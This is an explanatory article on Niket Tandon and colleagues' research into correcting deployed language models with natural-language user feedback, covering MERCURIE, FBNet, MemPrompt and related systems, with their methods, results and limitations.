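# Niket Tandon's work on correcting deployed language models through user feedback and memory

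## Background: correcting a model that is already in use

Niket Tandon is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In 2021 and 2022, he and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University built three systems, MERCURIE, FBNet and MemPrompt. Each lets a person correct a language model by describing its mistake in ordinary words, without changing the model itself.

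Users of a deployed model (one already in use rather than still in training) can easily run into mistakes that the model may repeat. For example, a user who wants a synonym for "good" might ask GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for a similar word and get "wood", which sounds similar. The user can rephrase the question and get a better answer, but the old wording can produce the same mistake next week, for this user and everyone else. In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) described users who saw a model repeat an error and had no way to give feedback that would make it more accurate over time. Feedback here means a user's comment in ordinary language on what the model got wrong.

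### Where a correction can go

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values inside it, called weights. Training sets the weights. From then on the output y depends on the input x and on the weights, written θ:

y = B(x; θ)

A frozen model, written as B throughout, is a model whose weights stay fixed. It doesn't learn from its users, so it will answer a question next month the same way it does today, apart from any randomness in how it picks its words.

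A correction can change any of three parts of the formula. Developers can change θ by retraining the model or editing selected weights. Someone can also change x, the input text, or repair y after the model has produced it.

Developers usually correct a model by retraining it, but this is a poor way to address a single user's complaint. Madaan and colleagues considered the cost and infrastructure prohibitive for models of GPT-3's size, and GPT-3's users had no access to its 175 billion weights. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) also noted that it is hard to predict how additional training data will change a model. The same weights contribute to answers on many subjects, so an adjustment that fixes one answer can change others, and the developer has to test the model again to find out which.

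Weight editing is meant to avoid this by altering only the weights that produce the wrong answer. In 2022 Madaan and colleagues judged the technique too limited for their purpose, because edits caused uncontrollable changes outside their intended scope. Tandon has since helped improve it. In 2023 he and other collaborators adapted an editing algorithm to commonsense judgements, and their edited versions of GPT-2, a small model even then, beat the best conventionally retrained ones by about 11 points on two test sets.

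How far editing can go depends on knowing where a model stores a given piece of knowledge, and researchers still disagree about this. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes two competing hypotheses, one placing facts mainly in a model's feed-forward layers and the other in its attention mechanism. It also covers newer work that looks for facts in the connections between the two. Some of the research it reviews suggests that unrelated facts share the same storage. If so, this would help explain why editing one fact can disturb another, and an edited model would need checking for side effects much as a retrained one does. The survey contrasts knowledge held in the weights with external stores, which a model can consult for specific and current information without slow retraining.

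Tandon's group did not change the model's weights, θ. MERCURIE and FBNet repair the output with a second model, the corrector (G), which turns a faulty output and a comment on it into a repaired one. MemPrompt changes the input by adding earlier feedback to the prompt, the text given to the language model. The corrector must be trained, though not again for every error, and feedback added to a prompt helps only if the model uses it properly. With both methods, a person can read a correction and delete it if it is wrong, which is much harder when a change is spread across billions of weights.

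### Programs that stored their failures

The idea of storing a failure with its remedy is much older than language models, and Tandon and his co-authors acknowledge that their work builds on it. Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presented HACKER, a problem-solving program that improved with practice. HACKER kept a library of procedures, each indexed by the type of problem it suited. It searched the library first, and if no procedure applied, it used more general knowledge to write a new one, which it could then generalise and add to the library.

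Sussman (1973) gives an example of the kind of repair he had in mind in *Progress Report*. A simulated hand that can lift only one block at a time has to build a tower with block A on B and B on C. HACKER's first program puts A on B, then fails to put B on C because the hand cannot lift B while A sits on top, and the program has marked "A on B" as a result it must not undo. HACKER traces the conflict to the order of the steps and patches the program to put B on C first. Sussman had not yet coded the debugging knowledge this example relies on when he wrote the report. Nearly half a century later, Tandon and colleagues introduced FBNet with an example of the same type of repair, correcting a plan that allowed driving to the zoo before getting into the car.

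Riesbeck (1981), in *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning*, came closer to the later systems. His program ALFRED dealt with everyday knowledge about political economics. When one of its rules for understanding a story failed, ALFRED stored the failure and its correction in an "exception episode" attached to that rule. The next time the rule failed, the program retrieved the stored episodes, which is the "failure-driven reminding" of the title. It modified the rule itself only when the accumulated exceptions fell into classes. A frozen model with a table of feedback works the same way, except that the model never changes, however many exceptions accumulate.

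Roger Schank's theory of dynamic memory, from the same years, gave the approach a basis in psychology. Schank proposed that people remember an experience by the expectation it violated, so a later surprise of the same kind reminds them of it.

Kristian Hammond's 1986 planner CHEF applied this to Szechwan cooking. Asked for a stir-fry of beef and broccoli, CHEF took a stored recipe for beef and green beans and swapped the vegetable. In simulation, the broccoli came out soggy because the beef gave off liquid as they cooked together. CHEF identified this cause, changed the recipe to cook the beef and broccoli separately, and stored the repaired plan along with the features that had predicted the failure (meat and a crisp vegetable in one pan). A later request for chicken and snow peas matched those features, so CHEF retrieved the earlier failure and started from the repaired plan.

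Two things had to change before the idea could work with a language model. HACKER and CHEF could find the cause of a failure because their programmers had written rules for the physics of blocks and the workings of a kitchen. Nobody has written such rules for everything people ask a language model, so Tandon's group had the user supply the explanation. The other change was when to search the memory. ALFRED's reminding began when the program detected a failure, but a language model usually gives no sign that it has failed. A system therefore has to retrieve the stored entry most similar to the new case and assume that similar cases go wrong in similar ways. Tandon and colleagues explicitly make it a condition of their method that if two examples contain similar errors, feedback on one should apply to the other.

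### Dictating an edit, or adding a fact

By 2021 two research groups had shown that a comment in plain language could immediately correct a neural model's error. *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) corrects database queries. A program called a parser translates a user's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and often gets it wrong. The user sees a plain-language explanation of the query and writes what should change, for instance "replace course id with program id". NL-EDIT converts the comment into a list of items to add to the query or remove from it, and applies the list mechanically.

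On 962 test cases, NL-EDIT fully corrected 41% of the faulty queries after one comment, against 25% for the best earlier system, and it reduced the number of errors in 72%. The comments account for only part of this improvement. A version of NL-EDIT given no feedback still corrected 20%, because parsers make systematic errors that a model can learn to fix unaided. The benefit also shrank as parsers improved. One round of feedback raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 61.6% with the parser whose mistakes NL-EDIT had trained on, but from 69.7% to 74.0% with RAT-SQL, a stronger parser. Elgohary and colleagues suspected that the remaining errors were in complicated queries, where they are harder to locate.

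Tandon's group was most concerned with the kind of comment NL-EDIT needed. Its accuracy fell sharply when a query required more than two edits, and it struggled with comments that described the desired query as a whole instead of the changes to make. In *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, the MERCURIE paper, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) objected that real users often give imprecise feedback, saying that something is wrong without saying how to fix it. The MemPrompt paper went further and asked why anyone who already knew the right answer would be using the model. That slightly overstates the problem with NL-EDIT, whose users judge an explanation of the query and need not know what the database will return, but they do have to know what a correct query would look like. The correction also applies only to that query, so a user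 who meets the same error in another question has to describe the edit again.

In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020), including Peter Clark, had users add knowledge instead of making edits. In their example, a model wrongly denies that a whale has a belly button. The user supplies the general fact "A mammal has a belly button", and the model combines it with what it learned in training, that a whale is a mammal, to reach the right conclusion.

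A model needs training to do this reliably. Talmor and colleagues first trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on about 31,000 generated examples, half of which left out the linking fact (whales are mammals) so that the model had to supply it. They then tested it on new true-or-false statements, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 65.2% without the helpful fact, 88.8% with the fact but not the link, and 99.7% with both.

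The remaining errors came from missing or wrong links between categories. Talmor and colleagues tested the model on these links separately. When it got all the relevant links right, it scored 99.7% even without those links in its input; when it got them all wrong, it scored 13%. Adding the correct links in the cases where the model lacked them raised the overall score from 88.8% to 98.3%. So the method works if the user happens to supply the missing link. A user who explains about mammals to a model that classes whales as fish will probably get the same wrong answer again, with no hint of the reason. Madaan and colleagues made this complaint in the MERCURIE paper, where they describe the model as a black box to the person giving feedback.

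The model also accepted false statements. Talmor and colleagues included some in a counting task, such as one listing Mick Jagger as a member of the Beatles, and the model counted him as a member. They warned that users could teach a system falsehoods and that somebody would have to monitor what it was told. They also said that a system able to retrieve a user's fact in later conversations would fix future mistakes as well as the present one, but they did not build the store of facts this would require.

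MERCURIE combines features from each of its predecessors: the user comments on a structure that the model shows them, as in NL-EDIT, and the comment need not say how to fix the error, as in the whale example. FBNet added the missing feedback memory (M), a growing table that pairs each input or output that went wrong with the user's comment on it.

### The people and the order of the papers

Tandon came to this work from research on common sense. According to Microsoft Research's *Niket Tandon* profile, he earned his doctorate in 2016 at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany under Gerhard Weikum, with a thesis that produced WebChild, then the largest automatically extracted collection of commonsense knowledge. He then joined the Allen Institute for AI, where he worked on the Aristo team, which built programs to pass science exams, and later led research on reasoning guided by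 feedback. He left in late 2024 and is now a principal research scientist at Microsoft Research in Bangalore, where he works on injecting guidance into language models and adapting AI assistants to private data.

Aman Madaan and Yiming Yang of Carnegie Mellon and Clark of the Allen Institute co-authored all the papers with Tandon. MERCURIE came out in April 2021, with Madaan, Tandon and Dheeraj Rajagopal as equal first authors. FBNet followed in December 2021 and was revised in 2022. MemPrompt came out in January 2022 and was presented at the EMNLP conference later that year. Tandon and Madaan share first authorship of FBNet and MemPrompt. MERCURIE and FBNet used the 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5, and MemPrompt used GPT-3.

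## Training a second model to make the repair: MERCURIE and FBNet

MERCURIE and FBNet both keep model B frozen and train a second model, G, to repair B's output. MERCURIE repairs graphs that explain an answer, while FBNet repairs plans for everyday tasks and also tries to reuse a comment on one plan to repair another.

### MERCURIE: repairing an explanation

MERCURIE's task is defeasible inference, a kind of reasoning in which new information can make a conclusion more or less likely. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, the premise is that the ocean causes erosion, and the hypothesis is that rocks become smaller. Learning that the waves are bigger strengthens the hypothesis, and learning that there are no waves weakens it. A program has to determine whether a new piece of information strengthens or weakens the hypothesis.

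To help with this, B draws an explanation graph for each question. Its nodes briefly describe events, and its edges show which events help or hurt others. Each node has a fixed role. One describes the new situation, another describes its opposite, and others describe the background conditions, the intermediate steps and the outcome. In the erosion case, a useful graph might lead from bigger waves to more force against the rocks, and then to smaller rocks.

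Nobody had a large collection of such graphs for defeasible questions, so the researchers trained B on WIQA, a set of 2,107 paragraphs about processes such as the spread of a virus, each with a graph of influences. They then applied B to defeasible questions, and two judges examined 100 of the resulting graphs. All had the right structure, but 70% repeated the same information in nodes that should have differed, and a graph explains very little if its nodes for a situation and its opposite are the same.

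The repair is a loop. A user looks at the graph y and writes a comment f. G takes the question x, the comment and the graph, and writes a new graph:

y ← G(x, f, y)

The user then looks at the new graph, and the loop ends when there is nothing left to complain about.

The comments in the experiments came from a simulated user, a rule-based program that looks for shared words between nodes and accounts for negation. The researchers used it to replace people, who found it tiring to compare every node with every other. The program's comments follow a formula, such as "C-, C+ are overlapping", where the labels stand for nodes.

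Writing corrected graphs by hand was also too slow, so the researchers took the targets for G's training from another generator. It received the direction of the effects along with the question, which made its graphs more varied. The researchers kept the pairs in which this generator's graph had no repeats, whether or not B's did.

Correction reduced the average number of repeated nodes per graph from 2.11 to 1.25, and the share of graphs with any repeat from 73.3% to 47.6%. Nearly half the graphs therefore still had repeated nodes, which the loop is meant to remove. The experiments passed each graph through G only once.

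To test whether cleaner graphs lead to better answers, Madaan and colleagues trained three versions of a small classifier. One received only the question, one received the question and the text of B's graph, and one received the question and the text of the corrected graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions.

| Questions | No graph | Uncorrected graph | Corrected graph |
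|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC (everyday events) | 78.3 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| SNLI (image captions) | 81.6 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| SOCIAL (social norms) | 86.2 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Average | 82.03 | 82.53 | 83.26 |

The corrected graphs raised average accuracy by about 1.2 points, but uncorrected graphs already added 0.5, so correction accounts for only about 0.7. The paper claims a gain of at least 1.2 points in every domain, but the gain on SOCIAL is 1.0.

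It is also unclear how much the comments contributed, because Madaan and colleagues did not test a corrector that received none. NL-EDIT could fix some database queries without comments, and G might likewise have learned to remove repeats just by training on cleaner graphs. The FBNet experiments do compare correctors with and without comments.

### FBNet: from a comment to an edit

In FBNet, B is proScript, a model Tandon had helped build. Given a goal, proScript writes a script, which is a list of steps with constraints on their order. Some steps, such as putting on the left sock and the right sock, can come in any order.

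In Tandon and colleagues' main example, a script for seeing an alligator allows "driving to the zoo" and "get in car" to happen in any order. The user comments, "Get in a car before driving." This is a general rule, so G has to work out which part of the script breaks it and what to change. G takes the script and the comment and predicts a single edit, which here should put getting into the car first. G estimates P(e | y, f), the probability of an edit e given the faulty script y and the comment f. An ordinary program then applies the edit and leaves the rest of the script unchanged. The researchers chose edits over complete new scripts because a short edit is easier to generate and check.

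FBNet then stores the faulty script and the comment in its feedback memory, M. Suppose that another user later asks how to get to the train station, and proScript lists "drive to the train station" before "get into the car". If the new script is similar enough to the stored one, FBNet retrieves the old comment, and G converts it into an edit that swaps the two steps, so the second user doesn't have to give any feedback. The paper's appendix shows G making this repair from a comment that people must get into a vehicle before driving anywhere, although a person had written that comment for that specific script.

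The method assumes that feedback can be reused between scripts with similar errors. It also assumes that B's outputs are repairable, meaning that they are nearly correct and a user can recognise and describe their errors. The researchers had some evidence for both assumptions. They read 30 of proScript's scripts and found about two mistakes in each, often a step that used an object before anyone had fetched it. One comment could cover many such cases.

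FBNet can't identify what is wrong with a new script, so it searches by overall similarity. It converts each whole script into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matches a new script to a stored one if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical scripts, is at least 0.9. The strict threshold helps keep out irrelevant comments, but it could also make FBNet miss a relevant one. For example, a plan for seeing an alligator and a plan for getting to work might share the driving error and little else.

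### Collecting comments to train the corrector

G is as large as B and has to be trained, although B stays frozen. The training requires examples of faulty scripts with comments and the correct edits, and a corrector for another task would need a new set of examples.

To gather the examples for *Interscript*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) picked about 400 scripts that were likely to contain many errors and showed each to three crowdworkers, next to a reference script. The workers said which script was worse and picked out its most serious error. They gave the error's type and location, explained it in a few words, and then explained it again as if to a five-year-old, which was meant to bring out the general principle. In one script, a person ironed a shirt after putting it on. The short explanation pointed this out, and the version for a child warned about burns from a hot iron.

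FBNet used only the explanations for a five-year-old, which the researchers considered the hardest to apply. They used 843 of the 1,542 examples for training, 154 for choosing the best version of G and 545 for testing.

The workers largely agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.90 on which script was worse and 0.75 on the type and location of the error. However, they had a reference script to compare against, which a real user would not have. This may matter little for everyday tasks, since most people know they have to get into a car before driving it. Tandon and colleagues expected useful comments to be harder to collect in specialised fields, such as database queries, because only experts could provide them.

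### How well FBNet used the comments

The first experiment used oracle feedback, meaning a comment written for the specific script being tested. G predicted the exact reference edit in 38% of cases, compared with 3.5% for the same model trained without comments, so nearly all of the improvement came from the comments.

When the researchers instead supplied an irrelevant comment, taken from a script with similar wording, exact match fell to 3%, so retrieving the wrong comment from memory can cancel the whole benefit of feedback. The Interscript dataset includes 2,026 examples with irrelevant comments, intended for training a model to ignore them, but the researchers did not use these examples to train FBNet.

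Exact match understates G's accuracy because it counts correct paraphrases as errors. The researchers read 50 of the failures and found that 36% were rewordings of the reference edit and another 16% were valid alternatives. They therefore estimated that about 70% of all G's edits were correct. They did not review the failures of the model without comments, so the true gap between the two models is unknown.

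Some of the real failures came from abstract comments. One script had a person walk to the locker room twice, and the comment was "you can't go where you already are". G swapped the two steps instead of deleting one. In other failures, G edited the wrong part of the script.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of repair, as these percentages from Tandon and colleagues show:

| Repair needed | Exact edit | Right type of edit |
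|---|---|---|
| Remove a wrong step | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Correct the order of steps | 45.1 | 72.8 |
| Let steps come in any order | 10.5 | 44.7 |
| Add a missing step | 2.8 | 65.5 |
| Stop steps from coming in any order | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The low score for missing steps is partly due to exact-match scoring. G has to write the new step itself, and "open car door" counts as wrong if the reference is "open the back door of the car". The zero in the last row is more awkward, because FBNet's main example seems to need exactly that repair. In that example, the alligator script, two steps could wrongly come in any order. The category may contain very few cases, though.

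### Testing the memory

The researchers had kept similar scripts out of the ordinary test set, so it could not show whether stored comments help. They therefore altered 72 test scripts so that the same repair would still apply to each. In about a fifth, they replaced a word with a synonym, such as "box" with "carton". In the rest, they switched to a comparable situation, such as from a bus to a train or from lifting blinds to opening an oven door. They then mixed the altered scripts with the originals in random order and ran FBNet on them, adding a comment to the memory after each one.

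Without comments, the model predicted the exact edit for 6.94% of the altered scripts, or about 5 of 72. Comments retrieved from memory raised this to 16.72% (about 12 scripts), and oracle feedback raised it to 22.2% (about 16). Retrieved comments therefore added about seven repairs, compared with about eleven for oracle feedback.

The paper's abstract reports a gain from memory of up to 7 points, but its table shows 10. The abstract's figure may be the number of additional scripts. Seven scripts is a small basis for a conclusion, and the test favoured the memory because every altered script closely resembled an original. The test shows that G can reuse a comment when the right one is in the memory, but not how often real users would make requests that similar.

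### Can people write useful comments on explanations?

Both systems assume that a person who sees a faulty explanation or plan can write a comment that leads to its repair. MERCURIE's comments came from a program, and FBNet's came from people who could see a reference script, so neither project tested this assumption under realistic conditions. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer in *What if you said that differently?*, which studies how an explanation's format affects the comments people write on it.

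They had GPT-3.5 read a passage and write an explanation, then answer a question using only that explanation, so repairing the explanation could repair the answer. They compared five explanation formats: quoted sentences, quotes with notes, a step-by-step procedure, subquestions and a decision tree. The questions came from Quoref, a general reading test, and PubMedQA, which uses medical research. The study recruited healthcare workers for the PubMedQA questions.

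The researchers chose questions that the model got wrong in all five formats, and collected 490 comments for Quoref and 555 for PubMedQA. Each comment gave the location and type of the error, described it and suggested a fix. The participants knew the correct answer but could not reveal it, so they were better informed than most users. Their comments were far more detailed than the vague complaints MERCURIE was designed for.

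GPT-3.5 still incorporated the comment in only about 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the format and the test. The final answer was correct in 30% to 39% of cases on Quoref and 9% to 20% on PubMedQA. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so randomly switching to one of the other two would have been right half the time. The questions were unusually hard, though. On questions the model had got wrong in only three formats, the final answer was correct in 38% to 73% of cases on Quoref and 14% to 45% on PubMedQA.

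The participants found quoted sentences the easiest format to comment on, probably because missing information is easy to point out. Yet on Quoref this format led to the fewest correct answers, and the step-by-step procedure led to the most. A designer who asks users which format they prefer to correct could therefore choose one that the model repairs badly.

### Who writes the comment in the later work

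In 2023 Tandon's group looked for ways to do without the human commenter. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), with Tandon as senior author, reversed FBNet's arrangement by training a small model to write the comments and leaving the repairs to a frozen GPT-3 more than 200 times its size. The small critic learned first from existing comments, then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when GPT-3's revised output came closer to the reference. On a task of putting words in alphabetical order, the critic's comments raised exact match from 63.7% to 66.1%. Simply telling GPT-3 to improve its answer gave 65.9%, and correct comments gave 75.9%, so the critic's comments were still much less useful than correct ones.

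*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) also removed the separate critic. One model wrote an answer, commented on it and revised it, with no extra training. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points on mathematics, where ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. In a sample of 35 failures, 94% came from a wrong comment and 6% from a faulty revision after a good comment.

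Later models show the same gap. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models up to five attempts at difficult problems. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90%, although the answers were scored on those same requirements. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that self-correction removed about 66% of errors on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, but turned up to 13% of all answers from right to wrong on harder reasoning and knowledge tests. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

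## Adding past feedback to the prompt: MemPrompt

Unlike MERCURIE and FBNet, which repair mistakes, MemPrompt tries to prevent them by adding an earlier user's comment to the prompt before the frozen model B answers. B is GPT-3, which can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, so the basic system doesn't need a trained corrector. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues designed MemPrompt for cases where GPT-3 misunderstands a user's request (*Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment*, 2022).

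### One question, step by step

A user asks a question, x, "What word is similar to good?" GPT-3 replies, "The homophone of good is: wood." (A homophone is a word that sounds the same as another, though "wood" only sounds similar to "good".) The first part, "The homophone of good is", is GPT-3's stated understanding of the question, u, and the last word is the answer, y.

The user wanted a synonym and can see from u that GPT-3 interpreted the question differently, so the user gives feedback, fb, explaining that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning". MemPrompt stores x and fb as a pair in its feedback memory, M, with the question, x, as the key for retrieving fb.

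Later, the same user or someone else asks, "What word is similar to surprised?" MemPrompt searches M for a similar question, finds the one about "good", and attaches its comment to the new question. GPT-3 now replies, "The synonym of surprised is: amazed." Its weights are the same as before, and only its input has changed:

without a stored comment: (u, y) = B(p, x)

with a stored comment: (u, y) = B(p, x, fb)

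Here p is the fixed part of the prompt. For questions about words, it contains ten worked examples. Five have the form x → u, y, such as "What is the synonym for surrogate?" followed by "the synonym for surrogate is substitute". They show GPT-3 how to state its understanding along with its answer. The other five have the form x, fb → u, y. In one, the question "what is like provident?" comes with the clarification "when I ask for like, I want a synonym", and the reply is "the synonym for provident is prudent". These five show GPT-3 how to use a comment, something FBNet's corrector had to learn through training.

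The retriever works like FBNet's, with the same similarity threshold of 0.9, but it compares questions instead of scripts. The design also has a component meant to discard irrelevant comments before they reach the prompt. In the version the researchers built, this component only joins the retrieved comment to the question, so the threshold is the only filter. Among later memory systems, *COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores the conditions under which each correction applies, and *MindMemOS* (2026) leaves out corrections that matter only for the current task.

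### Why the user comments on the understanding

Madaan and colleagues object that earlier systems relied on users knowing the right answer, when a user who knew it would have no reason to ask. MemPrompt avoids this problem by having users comment on u instead of y, so they need to know only what they meant. Someone who asks for a translation knows that they wanted one, even if they can't tell whether the result is correct.

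MemPrompt can only correct errors that show up in u, the model's stated understanding of the request. When a user asked for something that sounds like "seeder", the model correctly stated that it was giving a homophone but then wrongly answered "said". A user checking u would find nothing to correct.

A simulated user gave all the feedback in the experiments, so they did not test whether people can spot a misunderstanding. For the word questions, the researchers wrote 15 templates, three phrasings for each of five tasks, and paired each template with a clarification. When GPT-3 made an error, the program supplied the matching clarification. It therefore caught every error, identified the cause correctly, and never objected to a good answer. In the moral tasks described below, the simulated user gave feedback when the answer disagreed with the dataset's label. That requires knowing the right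 answer, which MemPrompt's users are not supposed to need.

Later research has not settled how often real users notice that a model has misunderstood their request. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who can read SQL, could not determine whether they catch a query that is wrong but shows no obvious sign of it, even though these users are experts and a query states very explicitly how the model understood the request.

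*Say It or Grab It?* (2026) presents an interface that relies less on the user's attention than MemPrompt does. It rearranges virtual objects in a mixed-reality headset in response to spoken commands. If its confidence in its interpretation is above 80%, it makes the change, reports its interpretation and lets the user undo the change. If its confidence is low or the command has several possible meanings, it asks the user before doing anything. MemPrompt has no such confidence check, so the user has to notice every misunderstanding.

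### Results on questions about words

The researchers compared three systems on 300 questions from each of two groups of tasks. The first was GPT-3 with only the fixed prompt. The second filled the prompt with as much recent feedback, relevant or not, as would fit in GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The third was MemPrompt. The table shows the share of questions each system interpreted correctly.

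| Task | No memory | Recent feedback | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Antonyms | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Homophones | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Use in a sentence | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Definitions | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| **All word relations** | **0.37** | **0.80** | **0.98** |
| Anagrams, first and last letter in place | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Anagrams, first two and last two in place | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
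| Rotated words | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Words with symbols inserted | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reversed words | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **All word scrambling** | **0.77** | **0.91** | **0.90** |

On word relations, retrieving one relevant comment worked much better than filling the prompt with past comments, which also cost about three times as much. On word scrambling, the two methods did equally well. Madaan and colleagues explain that instructions for unscrambling a word are less ambiguous, so GPT-3 had fewer misunderstandings to correct. Nearly all of MemPrompt's gain on scrambling came from reversed words and one kind of anagram.

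The researchers scored u rather than y, checking whether GPT-3 had named the right task, because they found that its answer was almost always correct when it had. This method can miss wrong answers. In a sample log published with the code, GPT-3 was asked for a word that sounds like "sonny" and gave "stunny" as the homophone, which the program marked as correct. Scoring the answers would have had problems too, since the reference answers wrongly list "made" as a homophone of "mane", for which MemPrompt gave the correct "main".

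Measuring u also made the test easier. The retrieved comment says "I want a synonym", and a correct u begins "the synonym for". The score of 0.98 therefore shows mainly that GPT-3 can repeat a task name from its prompt.

Finding the right comment was also easy. In the same log from Madaan and colleagues, the program removed the target word before searching, so the question matched a stored key exactly. With 15 phrasings and 300 questions, each phrasing came up 20 times on average, and one comment could handle all its later appearances. This fits the results, in which accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off within the 300 questions. The experiment shows that MemPrompt can stop GPT-3 from repeating a mistake on a phrasing it has seen before, but it provides much less evidence about new phrasings.

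Accuracy rose faster when the simulated user commented on every error than when it commented on half of them. In the researchers' error analysis, the retrieved comment had no positive effect in about 3% of cases.

Madaan and colleagues also tried questions in Hindi and Punjabi, written in Latin letters around an English word, and gave the feedback in English. For example, "foot ka vilom kya hai?" asks for the opposite of "foot". GPT-3 often misunderstood these questions, and the researchers report large gains from memory. This use is promising because a user could explain an unfamiliar expression once and then keep using it.

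For these languages, MemPrompt had no trained retriever and used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. This ignores meaning. For example, "ka ulta kya hai" and "ka vilom kya hai" both ask for an opposite, while "ka arth kya hai" asks for a definition. With the target word left out, the first phrase is four changes from the second but only three from the third. If the memory held comments on the second and third, a search using the first would wrongly retrieve the comment on the definition question.

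A final variant dealt with factual questions, such as which languages people speak in Canada. GPT-3 usually understands what such a question asks, so a comment on u would help little. The simulated user instead supplied the correct answer, so this variant needs a user who knows it. MemPrompt stored the answer with the question, and the prompt then contained 16 questions with answers, half fixed and half retrieved from earlier failures. Accuracy increased as the memory filled and the retrieved questions became more relevant. Early on, MemPrompt matched a question about Harper Lee's high school with one about what St Augustine did, but it later matched a question about John Mayer's college with one about Derek Fisher's.

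### Moral judgments and GUD-IR

In the moral tasks, GPT-3 takes a description of a situation and outputs a statement of what the question is about and a verdict of good, bad or okay. The feedback names a moral category in one version of the task and is free text in the other, such as "This question is about: messing with people's social media accounts."

These tasks are harder for the retriever because two situations can call for the same comment without sharing any words. Filling in a false time sheet at work and lying to one's parents about studying are both dishonest, but a search that compares descriptions may not match them. It may also retrieve a misleading comment from a situation that only looks similar.

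The researchers first tried to train an encoder, f, which converts a situation into a list of numbers. For two situations x₁ and x₂ with comments fb₁ and fb₂, training minimised

(cos(f(x₁), f(x₂)) − cos(fb₁, fb₂))²

The first cosine measures how similar the encoded situations are, and the second measures how similar their comments are. Reducing the squared difference should place situations close together when they call for similar comments, even if they are worded very differently. Training was unstable, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to extremely different situations having identical comments. With limited data, the encoder could not learn all the cases in which the same comment applies.

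Their solution, GUD-IR, uses a trained text generator such as T5 to produce a rough guess at the comment a user might give on the new situation. It then searches the stored comments, rather than the stored situations, for the one nearest to this guess and adds it to the prompt. For the time sheet, the generator might produce something about lying at work, which is much closer to a stored comment about dishonesty than the original description is. A person can also read the guess to find out why a search went wrong.

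| Type of feedback | No memory | Ordinary retrieval | GUD-IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral category | 48.3 | 60.0 | – |
| Free text | 34.4 | 38.5 | 45.2 |

With free text, ordinary retrieval added about 4 points, and GUD-IR added almost 7 more. The starting accuracy was very low, given that choosing randomly among the three verdicts would score about 33%. When GPT-3's output was sampled with some randomness, accuracy varied by as much as 10 points in either direction between runs, so the researchers turned the randomness off for these tasks. That makes the figures reproducible, but a difference of 4 points could still depend on details of the prompt.

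GUD-IR lacks part of MemPrompt's appeal because, although GPT-3 stays frozen, the generator needs training on situations that already have comments. Someone has to collect that feedback before the system can work well. The researchers also suggest taking the searchable comments from the same training data. The 45.2% therefore does not measure what a system could learn from its users if it started with an empty memory.

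It is also debatable whether the comments correct GPT-3's moral judgment. In one worked example, a parent has had an uncomfortable talk with a ten-year-old about puberty and feels like avoiding the child for a few days. The stated understanding is "being honest with your kids", and the verdict is "good". A model that judged the avoidance instead could reasonably answer "bad" and be marked wrong. Here the comment specifies which action to judge, so some of the improvement probably comes from clarifying the question. That fits MemPrompt's purpose but differs from teaching a model ethics, where the stated risk of conflicting or hostile feedback would matter more.

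### TeachMe: storing corrected facts

The user comments that MemPrompt usually stores cannot help if a model understands the question but has its facts wrong. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, addressed this problem with TeachMe, which stores facts supplied by users, and tested it with real people.

TeachMe backs each answer with a short argument that the user can inspect. It first turns every possible answer into a statement. A version of T5 with 11 billion weights then generates premises that should imply the statement, and judges whether each premise is true and whether the statement follows from the premises. TeachMe gives the answer with the highest-scoring argument.

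In one example, the user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes and gives as its reason that a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe incorporates this correction but still answers yes, now using the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The user marks that premise as false, and TeachMe reaches the right answer. The explanation lets the user see that a second false belief was blocking the correction, which a user could not have seen in the earlier whale example.

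TeachMe stores both corrections, and the one about copper later helps it answer a question about a copper pan. For each new question, it retrieves up to five facts by keyword search and adds them to the model's input. It also makes the model generate a separate candidate argument beginning with each retrieved fact, so that no fact is ignored.

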